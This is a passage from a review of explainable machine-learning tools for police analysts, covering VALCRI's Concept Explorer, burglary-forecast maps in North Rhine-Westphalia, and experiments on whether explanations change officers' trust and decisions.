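Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also worked on the permutation study by Borgonovo and colleagues, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. She argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. An opaque model also makes it harder to notice a mistyped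 record or weigh a fact the model lacks.

Her other main claim is that, for tables of meaningful features, readable models often predict about as accurately as opaque ones if developers put in the work. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

The case for explaining complex models rests partly on disputing that claim. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, and the burglary classifier supports this, since its table of eight outputs is more informative than any chart of it. But they say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a model of a supposedly readable type stops being readable once hundreds of features contribute, and that an explanation method that works on any model lets developers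 compare candidates. A force that has bought a finished classifier may also be able to explain it but not rebuild it. A readable model does not automatically improve its users' judgement, either. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at catching the models' mistakes.

Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model. A force can measure this by building both kinds of model from the same records and comparing them on later cases, with its own weights for missed offenders and false alarms. Rudin's position is strongest for tools like HART, which use a few dozen recorded features. HART barely outperformed Durham's custody officers in the preliminary results, so a simpler model would have had little advantage to lose. The position is weaker for software that searches free text, as VALCRI's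 did, because thousands of words can affect the result, too many for a short table of rules. Making a model readable also doesn't improve the records it uses, so even a three-line rule that counts previous arrests still depends on where the police have been making them.

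## Interfaces built for police users, and how their designers tested them

VALCRI ran from 2014 to 2018 and produced more than 75 software components, including timelines and lists of possible suspects. The most relevant here, the Concept Explorer, groups similar crimes for comparative case analysis and lets the analyst change the basis of the grouping. *Making Machine Intelligence Less Scary for Criminal Analysts* (Jentner, Sacha and colleagues, 2018) describes two years of work on it with police partners, including the unsuccessful versions.

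### Early versions of the Concept Explorer

Analysts in the partner forces compared cases by hand in a spreadsheet. Each row was a crime and each column a detail of it, such as the time of day or point of entry. The analysts filled in many of the cells by reading the free-text account of how the offender committed the crime.

The team's first prototype processed the text automatically and showed the crimes as points, with similar crimes close together, but did not show the table. *Human-centred Machine Learning through Interactive Visualizations*, a short account of the project, reports that analysts liked the speed but most found the machine learning "scary". They couldn't tell what the axes meant and asked which features characterised a group of similar crimes. They also wanted to group the crimes and adjust the weight of each heading themselves.

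In response, the team built a version that showed several arrangements of the same crimes side by side, each calculated differently. The designers expected the alternatives to bring out interesting patterns, but the extra charts only confused people. The team then cut the display down to one main chart. Analysts still had to choose a clustering method and type in its settings, and one told the developers, "Your clustering scares me to death!"

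The designers needed only a few sessions with real users, and no control group, to find that showing analysts more of the computation had made the tool harder to use.

### What the analyst sees and can change

Before displaying anything, the software picks out terms from each report, using word lists written for the type of offence. The burglary lists include parts of a building and colours. The software then looks for terms that recur in the same order. The order matters because "window" alone could be the way in or the way out, whereas "window, steal, door" probably means the burglar came in through the window and left through the door.

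A sequence becomes a feature only if it occurs in at least 5% of the selected reports, so the list of features changes when the analyst narrows the selection. Suppose 50 burglaries share an unusual method. In a selection of 2,000 reports, they make up 2.5%, so the method does not appear in the display. If the analyst narrows the selection to 500 reports that include the same 50, they make up 10% and the method appears.

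The current version has five linked views:

- a map of crimes, with one dot per report, where closeness means shared features and colour shows the cluster
- a map of features, where two features are close if they occur in the same crimes
- a table with clusters as rows and features as columns, which shows how common each feature is in each cluster and opens to the individual reports
- a list of features, where the analyst can set a weight or keep only the crimes with (or without) a feature
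- a log of the weights and settings used so far.

When the analyst raises a feature's weight, the software recalculates the similarities and the dots glide to new positions. The clusters keep their old members and colours until the analyst asks for a new clustering. Earlier versions moved the dots and reclustered them at the same time, and analysts lost track of what had caused each change. Now they can see whether an existing group holds together when a feature gains weight or is removed. The team also replaced the technical names ("K-means" became "non-overlap"), and added a single slider to control the number of clusters.

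Jentner and colleagues describe an example that recurred in their training sessions. An analyst examines school burglaries, and the maps show that "door", "window" and "rear" account for most of the differences between reports. The analyst raises the weights of "door" and "window" and clusters the reports again. This produces four clusters: reports with doors, with windows, with both and with neither. Raising the weight of "rear" and clustering again splits them further.

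A different arrangement of the dots then shows a few small rings of crimes with identical features, including "climb roof". The analyst filters for that feature, which leaves 46 reports. A sequence now needs to occur in only about two reports to be displayed, so longer, more specific sequences appear. One is "climb roof skylight", and the analyst can group those burglaries into a cluster.

### Clusters are not predictions

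The Concept Explorer explains clustering, which has to be tested differently from classification. A classifier learns from cases with known answers, such as pairs of burglaries known to share an offender, so its output for a new pair can be right or wrong. Clustering has no known answers to learn from, and the software groups reports that are similar under weights the analyst has chosen.

In the following invented example, the distance between two burglaries is the total weight of the features on which they differ.

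| Burglary | Door | Rear | Jewellery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | Yes | No | No |
| R | No | Yes | Yes |

If every feature has a weight of 1, P is at distance 2 from Q and distance 1 from R, so R is the closest match to P. If the analyst raises the weight of "door" to 3, P is still at distance 2 from Q but is now at distance 3 from R. Q becomes the closest match, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the three crimes.

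An analyst who already suspects that one offender is forcing doors can therefore raise that weight until a neat group forms, and then take the group as confirmation. The tool's stability checks don't prevent this, because they show only whether a group persists when the method or weights change. A very stable group can still contain burglaries by ten different people.

The log offers some protection because a supervisor or a court could use it to see how the analyst arrived at the group. VALCRI's board on security, ethics, privacy and law thought it crucial when analysts have to justify their decisions, but the analysts did not find it particularly useful. Later reviewers pointed out that it lacked the labels and actual weights that a written report would need.

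### How the VALCRI team tested its work

The designers worked regularly with one police officer with long experience of analysis, and less often with groups from several European forces. In the later sessions, analysts carried out set tasks on a given collection of crimes. They solved the tasks "reasonably well" with guidance from the developers, but were much more hesitant on their own. Jentner and colleagues give no scores or number of participants for these sessions. They noticed that participants kept returning to the table, even where comparing crimes that way took much more effort.

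Jentner and colleagues collected comments on the current version from an internal expert who works as a developer and data analyst, building software for police forces. They also showed it to an unreported number of German criminal investigators from outside the project, who had received no training. The investigators found the tool very complex at first glance but relevant to analysts' work, and said that users would need to be able to add new concepts as criminals changed their methods. Everyone agreed that the table was easy to understand. Nobody did the same task with a spreadsheet for comparison.

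Jentner and colleagues conclude from expert feedback that the design had made the computation less scary. The analysts who had seen the earlier versions could judge that, but the German investigators had no earlier version to compare it with. *Human-centred Machine Learning through Interactive Visualizations* goes further, stating that the tool makes analysis more effective and efficient, but gives no figures.

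The 214 officers who evaluated VALCRI as a whole came from 16 countries. Europol and a NATO intelligence centre also took part. According to CORDIS, London's Metropolitan Police and the Pasco County Sheriff's Office in Florida also installed the system for trials with real data. VALCRI's *Project Periodic Report* (2018) describes both as still loading their data, so the trials had produced no results when the project ended.

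Outside researchers would struggle to fill the gap. West Midlands Police supplied three years of real records, which the project anonymised for development. Internal tests then showed that people could still be identified from the free text, so the project decided not to release the data. That was surely right, but it means nobody else can run a rival tool on the same records.

### Showing goals and constraints

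In another part of VALCRI, Paudyal and Wong (2018) took a different approach to transparency. Their paper, *Algorithmic opacity*, uses an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram from cognitive engineering that puts a system's purposes at the top, its functions in the middle and its working parts at the bottom. A reader moves up the diagram to find out why a part exists and down it to find out how the system achieves a purpose. Paudyal and Wong used it to identify relationships and constraints in VALCRI that are relevant to ethical goals.

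In a hypothetical version for crime linking, the top level might state the purpose, "find series without casting suspicion unfairly". Below it would be the function "compare crimes by method", and below that a list of permitted features that leaves out ethnicity. An analyst who saw that a group of crimes depended heavily on postcode could follow the links upwards and ask whether relying on postcode was compatible with the purpose.

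Feature bars can show that postcode counted for a lot, but not why the designers allowed it. But the diagram describes what the designers intended, so it would look the same if a programming error had let a forbidden feature through. It also can't help an analyst decide which of today's suggested links is wrong. Paudyal and Wong's abstract describes the hierarchy as potentially valuable for transparency and mentions no test with users. Wong later worked on Pan, a question-answering system for investigators that features in the experiments described in the next section.

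### Burglary forecasts in North Rhine-Westphalia

Florian Stoffel, one of the Concept Explorer's designers, also worked with the state criminal investigation office of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany on a pilot project to forecast domestic burglary. *Transparency in Interactive Feature-based Machine Learning* (Stoffel, 2018) describes two tools from this project. The project team chose a decision tree to make the forecasts, mainly for its transparency. An analyst can follow any area's risk score from the first question in the tree to the last.

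The first tool drew the borders of the areas that receive risk scores. Their position matters because eight burglaries in one street may all count towards one area or be split four and four between two. Stoffel notes that American systems often use a grid of squares, for example 150 metres wide, but argues that European cities need irregular shapes because they grew without a block plan.

Analysts at the state office could draw on commercial data with 112 features for individual buildings, 121 for road sections, 361 for residential quarters and 104 for municipalities. Each feature had a checkbox and a bar for setting its weight from 1 to 100. The analyst also chose settings such as the number of areas before starting the calculation, which took two to six minutes for a metropolitan area with about 35,500 buildings.

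The result was a map that showed every building as a dot, coloured by the area it belonged to. The analyst could add satellite images as a background. The analyst could also drag a border, and the software would reassign the buildings on either side. Earlier results stayed in a list, and the map kept its position when the analyst switched between them, so that differences stood out.

As in the Concept Explorer, the user chose the weights for the clustering, and the analysts judged the result by eye. If a border cut through a neighbourhood that looked uniform from above, they might ask for fewer areas and run the clustering again. Stoffel reports that the new areas were more homogeneous than the residential quarters in the commercial data, and says this could benefit the forecasts. The state office could test this by training the same model on both sets of areas and comparing how well the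 two versions predicted later burglaries.

### Forecasts on a map: polimaps

The second tool, polimaps, showed the finished forecasts to local police. *polimaps* (Stoffel, Post and colleagues, 2018) places the tool at the end of a five-step process. Analysts at the state office prepare the data, build the model and compute the forecasts. Local police then inspect the forecasts on a map and pass them on to officers in the field.

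The map shades each area by its risk score. Users can lay other data over it, such as last week's offences or household income, as points or as a heat map. They can filter offences by date, weekday, hour and a few other properties, and a bar shows what share of the records each filter has removed. If they drag a rectangle over part of the map, a side panel summarises the data inside it. They can also click an area to remove it from the forecast or restore it, and send the finished map to officers as a PDF.

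Changing a filter redraws the offences, and removing an area changes which places the police will attend to. Neither action reruns the model, so users can't see how the score would change if a fact about the area were different. The map doesn't show the path through the decision tree either, and Stoffel acknowledges that it includes no information from inside the model. Users can plot most of the model's input features beside its forecasts to look for connections.

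This is a weak kind of explanation. Even if the dark areas on the map lie near a motorway, the user still doesn't know whether the tree used distance to a motorway for any of them. With enough layers to choose from, one will match the dark areas by chance.

One of Stoffel's illustrations, which uses public data from Chicago, shows how easily a map can suggest an explanation. Two concentrations of prostitution offences lie along an expressway, some way from the nearest police stations. Stoffel remarks that this could give the impression that people deliberately stay away from the police, and suggests that passing traffic may play a part. Both ideas are worth checking, but the map would look the same if officers had concentrated their enforcement there.

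The shading could mislead in the same way as HART's "high" rating. Risk scores run from 0 to 1, and an officer could easily read a score of 1 as near certainty.

The designers let local analysts remove areas because they wanted them to engage with the forecasts instead of just accepting what the state office sent, and to add local knowledge that the model lacked. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, but it also lets an analyst delete any forecast that contradicts a hunch. A force could find out whether removals more often reflect local knowledge or hunches by logging the removed areas and comparing later burglaries there with those in retained areas that had similar scores. This comparison would work best before the force uses the forecasts to direct patrols, because patrols might prevent some of the burglaries.

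### What six users reported

The developers released 46 versions of polimaps over ten months and changed it in response to comments. Users had trouble writing filters as text queries, for instance, so the team replaced the queries with buttons and menus. The team also removed the option to join conditions with "or", which made filters less flexible but harder to get wrong.

Two months after the final version went into use, six users (two data analysts and four trained police officers) filled in a questionnaire. They judged the heat map useful and felt that they understood its settings, but gave the tool lower scores for how easy it was to learn and remember. In written comments, users asked for ways to export map files and annotate the map. They also said that the heat map, which recalculates as the user zooms, required technical knowledge that not everyone has.

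The questionnaire covered terminology, ease of use, appearance and similar matters, including whether users thought they understood the heat map. It did not test their understanding or measure whether anyone had chosen better places to patrol, and no group worked without the tool. Even so, Stoffel and colleagues called polimaps "a success story", and the state police were considering it for use by any of their more than 40,000 employees.

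That is fairly reasonable for a map viewer, because people who work with maps all day can tell whether a new program saves them trouble. A claim that police prevent more burglaries with it would need different evidence, and Stoffel and colleagues don't make that claim. They write that nobody had yet proven that predictive policing systems had positive effects, partly because weather, large events and gaps in the data make the systems' results hard to interpret.

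### A tool for studying a classifier's mistakes

Stoffel's thesis also describes Minerva, which is closer to the feature displays of the previous section because it works with a true classifier. He built it for computational linguists who sort documents into two categories. The user starts with a ranking of the features, looks at how they affect each category and how their values are distributed, and can then open the affected texts. This is meant to help the user find and redesign features whose values often accompany errors. For example, the word "enjoy" usually indicates a positive text but indicates a negative one in the phrase "didn't enjoy".

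Minerva wasn't made for police, but it shows the conditions under which a classifier is usually wrong more directly than most tools in this section. Police users need to know those conditions to rely on a classifier appropriately. A similar display for crime reports might show that errors were common in reports where the burglar left through the window, so an analyst could read those reports more carefully. Such a display needs cases with known answers. Police forces have these for some tasks, such as sorting reports by type of offence, but largely lack them for others, such as linking unsolved crimes.

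### Explaining warnings about officers

Some American police departments use classifiers in early intervention systems, which estimate each officer's risk of an "adverse incident" with the public so that supervisors can step in with training or support. *Visualizing Meta-Explanations in Early Intervention Systems for Police Departments* (Crockett, Walsh and colleagues, 2017) presented a prototype display for such a system.

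Crockett and colleagues started from the complaint that a feature importance chart may show a supervisor that a feature matters to the prediction but not why. If the longest bar is for the number of night shifts, the supervisor might conclude that tired officers lose their temper, that night shifts involve more confrontations, or that the department assigns those shifts to its least experienced staff. Each explanation calls for a different response, from shorter shifts to better supervision. The researchers wanted their tool to interpret importance in a way that would help users "understand, trust, and take action" on a prediction.

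This goal is more ambitious than showing the model's arithmetic, and riskier. A supervisor who reads a persuasive explanation of why night shifts matter to a prediction can easily mistake it for an explanation of what causes misconduct, and an officer's career may depend on that interpretation. The abstract describes a prototype but gives no results from testing it with users. A useful test would give supervisors identical warnings with and without the added explanation, and check whether they could tell which conclusions the data supported.

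### Sibyl and the child-welfare screeners

The closest parallel outside policing is Sibyl, an interface for child-welfare screeners that Zytek and colleagues published in 2021. The screeners read reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Like Durham's custody officers, they may have a risk score beside the case record, and they know things about the case that aren't in the model's data.

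The researchers first worked with screeners to find out what made such scores hard to use. The problems included lack of trust, uncertainty about what to do when screeners disagreed with a score, and unease about reducing a family's situation to one number. The researchers chose feature attributions for each case as the most promising remedy, and built Sibyl to display them.

They then ran two formal user studies, one with 12 people who were not screeners and one with 13 experts, and turned the feedback on the tool into guidelines for designers of similar displays. Sibyl's testing is better documented than that of the police tools in this section, with a stated number of participants and separate groups of experts and non-experts. But the studies mainly produced opinions and design advice, which do not show that screeners who use Sibyl choose the right families to investigate.

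Measuring that would be hard even with many more screeners. If an agency doesn't investigate a report, it may never learn whether the child was in danger. Removing a child is also the agency's own decision, so using removals as the correct answer would partly test whether screeners agree with their colleagues. Police face the same problem when they use arrests to judge a forecast.

### What feedback to designers can establish

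The tests of the police tools can be set side by side.

| Tool | Who gave feedback | On what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Explorer | One internal expert and an unstated number of German investigators | The current version, as shown to them | Nothing |
| VALCRI as a whole | 214 officers from 50 agencies | The system during the last nine months | No control group reported |
| Tool for drawing forecast areas | Analysts at the state office | Maps of trial clusterings | Other clusterings, by eye |
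| polimaps | Two analysts and four officers | Questionnaire after two months' use | Nothing |
| Abstraction hierarchy | No user test mentioned | | |
| Display for early intervention systems | No user test mentioned | | |

Small groups of users are good at finding faults in a tool. If 30% of users would have trouble with a feature, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen users does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. One complaint can be enough to act on, because developers can check it themselves. If a user reports that the weights are missing from the log, for example, developers can look at the log instead of testing more users.

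If six randomly chosen users all say they like a tool, as many as 39% of all users could still dislike it, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The people who test police software are seldom chosen at random. Often they have volunteered, or their force has sent them because they are comfortable with computers.

VALCRI's 214 participants would have been more than enough for a controlled experiment. If analysts reached the right answer in 60% of cases with a spreadsheet and 70% with a new tool, a researcher would need about 350 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 cases per analyst, that would require 18 analysts in each group, and rather more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

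Users can't easily judge whether their decisions have improved. An analyst who links two burglaries may wait months to learn whether the link was right, and often never finds out. Analysts can notice right away that the work goes faster or feels more orderly, and they could naturally assume that the results are better too.

### Is the problem peculiar to policing?

Research on visual tools for machine learning has the same gap. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers on interactive displays meant to help experts understand or improve models. In most of them, the researchers promised concrete improvements to a model or the process around it, but more often than not they had not tested for those improvements directly. The sample includes iForest and RuleMatrix, the tree and rule displays mentioned in the previous section.

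About 77% of the papers Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed drew on experts to decide what a tool should do, but many didn't explain how they chose them. Half consulted specialists in machine learning, and only five consulted specialists in the field where the model would be used. The same few people often helped design a tool and then evaluated it. Subramonyam and Hullman also criticise the reliance on well-known data sets and on explanation methods that may not be faithful to the model.

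Their sample left out papers mainly about trust or about how people use a finished model, so the percentages don't describe police tools. By this standard, the police projects did well in one respect, because their designers worked for years with the people who would use the software. The drawback is that these regular partners end up judging functions they asked for, in a tool they have had time to get used to. Jentner and colleagues say that their users grew more confident partly through training. The German investigators, who were new to the Concept Explorer, called it very complex, and a newly hired analyst would probably react more like them.

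Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that researchers write down the conditions on which their results depend. For the Concept Explorer, the team might state that it developed the word lists mainly for burglary, that users did well with a developer beside them, and that the tool could handle 2,000 crimes and 300 features. A force that wanted to use the tool for fraud, without a developer present, would then know that the results did not cover its situation.

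Testing whether the Concept Explorer improves judgement would require crimes whose offenders are known. Jentner and colleagues cite an earlier study of 86 solved commercial burglaries by 43 serial offenders, and a set like this could be used. Researchers would hide the offenders' identities, give the Concept Explorer to half the analysts and a spreadsheet to the rest, and ask both groups to identify which burglaries were committed by the same offender.

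The 86 burglaries form 3,655 pairs, and if each offender committed exactly two, only 43 of those pairs are true links. An analyst who called every pair unrelated would be right 98.8% of the time without finding a single series, so the researchers should count missed links and false links separately. They would also have to allow for how the crimes were solved. Detectives may have caught some of these offenders because their burglaries looked alike, and a tool that groups similar reports would do better on those crimes than on the unsolved ones in an analyst's queue.

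## Experiments with police officers and intelligence analysts

In three experiments, researchers gave an explanation to some people with police or intelligence experience and withheld it from others. In the first, explanations had no detectable effect on officers' trust, and in the second, they had no detectable effect on the quality of patrol decisions. In the third, analysts who could read how a search tool worked misunderstood it less often. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each team explained and measured.

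### Trust in advice about escape routes

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers up to three short online scenarios in which they had to help fence off the area around a crime: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A map showed the crime, the direction in which the offenders had fled and two places where the officer could go. An AI system recommended one of the places, and the officer then chose between them. The researchers invented the advice but modelled the system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

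The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to establish which location in each scenario they would normally expect. For example, officers said that cash machine robbers almost always escape in fast cars along a highway, so the location near the highway was "congruent" with professional judgement and the other was "incongruent". The researchers randomly assigned which location the system recommended to each officer and whether it gave a reason.

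Each reason was one sentence long. For the location near the highway, officers read that robbers often flee that way. For the other location, they read that the robbers would then be unable to escape into the neighbouring town. In the burglary scenario, the reason was either that the location lay on the quickest route to Germany or that burglars often take quiet roads. These are local explanations, but they contain no charts or feature attributions.

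Four local police departments forwarded the survey to about 400 officers. Of these, 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on five items, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust). The averages were as follows.

| Recommended location | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Congruent | 5.26 | 5.25 |

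Congruence raised trust by an estimated 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003). Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40 (p = .328). The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect of explanations about as large as the estimate for congruence.

Judging by the averages, explanations seem to have helped only incongruent recommendations, which gained 0.25 points. Selten and colleagues had preregistered a hypothesis about an interaction between explanation and congruence, but dropped it from the article's main hypotheses because they found little support for it in earlier research. They still tested it and found no significant effect (p = .42), though 294 responses are few for testing an interaction.

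An imbalance between the groups may account for part of the congruence effect. Officers who received a congruent recommendation without an explanation reported the most general trust in technology, at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those given an incongruent one without an explanation. These two groups differed by 0.53 points in their trust in the recommendation. The two groups that received explanations had almost the same general trust in technology, and their trust in the recommendation differed by only 0.27 points. Selten and colleagues consider the imbalance too small to matter, and suggest that congruent advice may itself have made officers trust technology more.

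The article's title also overstates its results. Officers trusted incongruent recommendations somewhat less than congruent ones, but still gave them average ratings above the scale's midpoint of 4, so they did not distrust them.

Selten's master's thesis, *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms in Street-Level Police Work?* (2021), is an earlier account of the same experiment with the same 124 officers, so it should not count as a second experiment.

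### Did the officers follow the advice?

Selten and colleagues found that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (p = .045). Their regression implies that officers followed the system in about 58% of scenarios, and that the rate rose from 52% at a trust rating of 4 to 63% at a rating of 6. If trust caused this difference, the extra 0.38 points of trust from congruence would have raised the rate by only about two percentage points. But trust may not have caused it, because an officer who has already decided to go to the recommended location has a reason to rate the recommendation highly.

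The article does not report separately how often officers followed congruent and incongruent recommendations, so readers can't check the claim that officers tend to ignore advice that contradicts their judgement. The guide by Sayer and colleagues repeats this claim.

The researchers also asked some participants to choose a location without a recommendation. They left this group out of the analysis because they could not use it to test the hypotheses they had registered. This group's choices would have shown how often officers chose the expected location unaided, and therefore whether the advice changed anyone's decision.

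Officers agreed with the system 58% of the time overall, which hints that it influenced some of their choices. The system recommended the congruent location in 132 of the 294 scenarios (45%), so officers who ignored it and always chose that location would have agreed with it 45% of the time. If they had chosen that location in most scenarios but not all, agreement would still have been below 50%. Some officers therefore probably followed the system's recommendation even though it was not the usual choice. This is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that AI systems do not overturn professional judgements.

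### Confirmation bias or good sense

Unbiased officers would also show the congruence effect that Selten and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias, because a recommendation is more likely to be right when it matches an officer's own view. Suppose that officers and the system each choose the better of two locations 70% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in 49 and both wrong in 9, so they will agree in 58. The system will be right in 49 of those 58 cases (84%), but in only 21 of the 42 cases where they disagree (50%).

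The experiment's scenarios had no correct location, so the researchers could not distinguish bias from good sense, or calculate over-reliance, under-reliance or decision accuracy. This also undermines their more optimistic conclusion that officers can correct faulty AI systems. Officers who place less trust in advice that conflicts with their expectations will catch the system's errors if those expectations are good, but will otherwise reject its best advice.

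The explanations also gave officers little useful information. An officer who already expects robbers to use the highway learns nothing from reading that they often do. The reasons given for the incongruent locations were just as plausible, and none of them indicated how often the system was right or what information it lacked. To check that officers had noticed the explanations, the researchers asked them how detailed each recommendation was. Officers rated the explained recommendations as more detailed, but the researchers did not test whether officers understood the system better.

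These results come from officers using a system for the first time. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have used very reliable systems for years, and they recommend studying repeated use. They add that officers in the field often work in small teams and under time pressure. Members of the public may react differently from officers. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), explanations in any form raised citizens' trust.

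### Decisions about patrol hotspots

A later experiment by Dutch researchers did have correct answers, and its explanations were much closer to the feature displays described earlier. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of several hotspots on a map should receive a police patrol. They first tested 12 retired Dutch officers aged 65 to 70, because serving officers were reluctant to take part while the EU's new AI law was under discussion. They then repeated the study with 180 members of the public, recruited online.

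Each participant completed a practice round and eight scored rounds. In a scored round, they:

1. read investigation notes, which included an officer's diary and intelligence from another unit, and chose a hotspot
2. saw which hotspot the AI assistant recommended, with or without an explanation
3. made a final choice
4. rated their trust in the assistant from −100 to +100 and the usefulness of the explanation from 1 to 7.

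Participants had three minutes to select a hotspot. They gained 10 points for a correct choice and lost 10 for a wrong one, and did not learn their scores until the end.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no explanation, text, a visual display, or both. The text gave the assistant's confidence as a percentage, the main factors behind the recommendation with a percentage for each, a similar past case and some sources of uncertainty. The factors included recorded crime, geography, time and weather. The visual display showed the same information. The assistant's training on ten years of Dutch crime data was hypothetical, and the researchers wrote the explanations from a template. The experiment tested how people respond to this style of explanation, but a real classifier might not produce explanations this tidy.

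No form of explanation made a detectable difference to any of the four measures of appropriate trust. One was appropriate reliance, as defined at the start of this reference, and another was whether participants preferred the assistant when it was the more trustworthy source. The other two were how often participants switched to the assistant's choice and how often they ended up agreeing with it, neither of which shows whether the advice was good.

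On average, the retired officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds, and members of the public chose it in three. The assistant recommended the correct hotspot in four rounds, and the investigation notes pointed to it in five. So members of the public would have done better by accepting every recommendation, and better still by following only the notes.

### Whether the explanations could have helped

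Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that in real life nobody can prove which hotspot is correct, so they assigned the correct answers to create different combinations of right and wrong advice. They also classified the assistant as trustworthy or untrustworthy in each round, based on the location data it had, and classified the notes by the officer's experience of the area. The counts below come from their plan of the rounds.

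| Source of advice | Rounds when right | Rounds when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, trustworthy | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant, untrustworthy | 2 | 2 |
| Notes, high trustworthiness | 4 | 0 |
| Notes, low trustworthiness | 1 | 3 |

The assistant was right half the time whether or not it was classified as trustworthy, so judging its trustworthiness perfectly from an explanation would not have helped a participant decide whether to accept its advice in that round. The notes were much more informative. Someone who followed the notes when their trustworthiness was high, and otherwise followed the assistant, would have been right in six rounds out of eight. All participants saw the notes, including those who received no explanation.

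An explanation might still have exposed some errors through other details. Explanations also made no difference to whether participants preferred the more trustworthy source, a measure that did not depend on the assigned answers. The result is therefore some evidence against this kind of display, but weak evidence about explanations whose contents vary with the quality of the advice.

The study's size is another limitation. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited only enough members of the public to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The 12 retired officers were far too few to show that police experience makes no difference.

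### Ratings of trust and usefulness

Among the retired officers, those who saw text and visuals together gave the assistant an average trust rating of 61, compared with 41 for the other three conditions. Mehrotra and colleagues call this increase significant in their discussion, but they report no statistical test of it. With twelve people in four conditions, each condition had about three people, so one person's attitude could change an average considerably. One officer in the condition without explanations thought the use of AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong" and had rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 before starting. The higher ratings should therefore not be read as an effect of the combined display. The 180 members of the public showed no such difference in trust (p = .479).

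Members of the public rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation. The reported test is F(3, 1436) = 4.35, p < .005. The F statistic compares differences between the conditions with differences within them. The second number in brackets is the 1,440 ratings minus the four conditions, which means the test treats every rating as independent, although 180 people gave eight ratings each.

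But eight ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, and the calculation should allow for this. Even a correlation of 0.1 between one person's ratings would reduce F to about 2.6, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The real correlation was probably higher.

The printed size of the effect is also wrong. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that the conditions account for, follows from the other figures:

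(3 × 4.35) / (3 × 4.35 + 1436) = 0.009.

The paper gives 0.2, so the conditions account for about 1% of the variation in the ratings, not 20%. The comparison is odd in any case, because participants in the condition without explanations had none to rate.

In written comments, half of the retired officers said they had followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the assistant's recommendation. One found the visual explanation overwhelming. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work. Complicated explanations may have led these people to rely on the assistant too much, which the explanations were meant to prevent.

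Mehrotra and colleagues take the comments as evidence of confirmation bias in both groups. The comments are suggestive, but a better test would be to compare how often people kept a wrong first choice when the assistant agreed with it and when it did not. The study recorded each person's first choice, which would allow this comparison. The researchers report neither the comparison nor separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

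### Understanding a search tool

The third experiment used Pan, the question-answering system mentioned in the previous section, to test a different kind of explanation. An investigator asks a question in ordinary language, such as which vehicles a certain person owns. Pan identifies the type of question, runs a series of searches and displays the answer as a network graph, in which lines connect people, phones, vehicles and organisations.

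Pan's designers based its search processes on interviews with four experienced analysts, each of whom described a memorable investigation. From the interviews, the designers inferred 658 specific questions that the analysts had needed to answer. They organised the processes according to a model of how experts make decisions quickly by recognising familiar situations. Analysts can read a description of the goals and constraints of each process that Pan runs.

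The constraints matter because two questions that look alike can trigger different searches. If the analyst asks what is "associated" with a person, Pan searches only for direct links. If the analyst asks what is "connected", it searches for the shortest chain of up to three links. Suppose one suspect used a phone registered at the address of a company where another suspect works. That chain has four links (suspect to phone, phone to address, address to company, company to the other suspect), so Pan would not find it. An analyst who didn't know about the limit could conclude from the empty result that the suspects were not connected.

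Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, recruited ten analysts from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. All had at least three years' experience in work involving network analysis. Both groups of five saw the network graph, but only one group could also read the descriptions of goals and constraints. The experiment therefore tested what the descriptions added to the graph, rather than comparing a visual explanation with none.

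The analysts investigated the sale of an illegal firearm. A phone owned by a known criminal had received a text message offering to buy a gun, and the analysts had to form a hypothesis about who owned the sender's phone. The scenario came from a real investigation, and the data did not prove any one answer. The researchers expected most analysts to settle on a man with links to both the phone and an organised crime group.

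Because of the pandemic, the sessions took place by video call. Each analyst watched Pan on a shared screen and told a researcher what to ask it. The researcher followed a script, regularly asking what the analyst was thinking and what concerned them. Hepenstal and colleagues then coded the transcripts for remarks that showed understanding or misunderstanding of either the system or the scenario. They converted the counts to rates per ten minutes and counted gaps of more than three minutes between questions.

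| Outcome predicted for analysts with descriptions | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|
| More understanding of the system | .042 |
| Less misunderstanding of the system | .005 |
| Fewer long delays | .009 |
| More understanding of the scenario | .485 |
| Less misunderstanding of the scenario | .364 |

Some of the remarks show how the descriptions helped. One analyst assumed that if Pan had found no path between two entities, no path existed. After reading the description, the analyst realised that the search stopped at three links. Later, when Pan returned the shortest path between two businesses, the same analyst wanted to look for other paths. Another analyst switched from asking about "associations" to asking about "connections" to widen the search.

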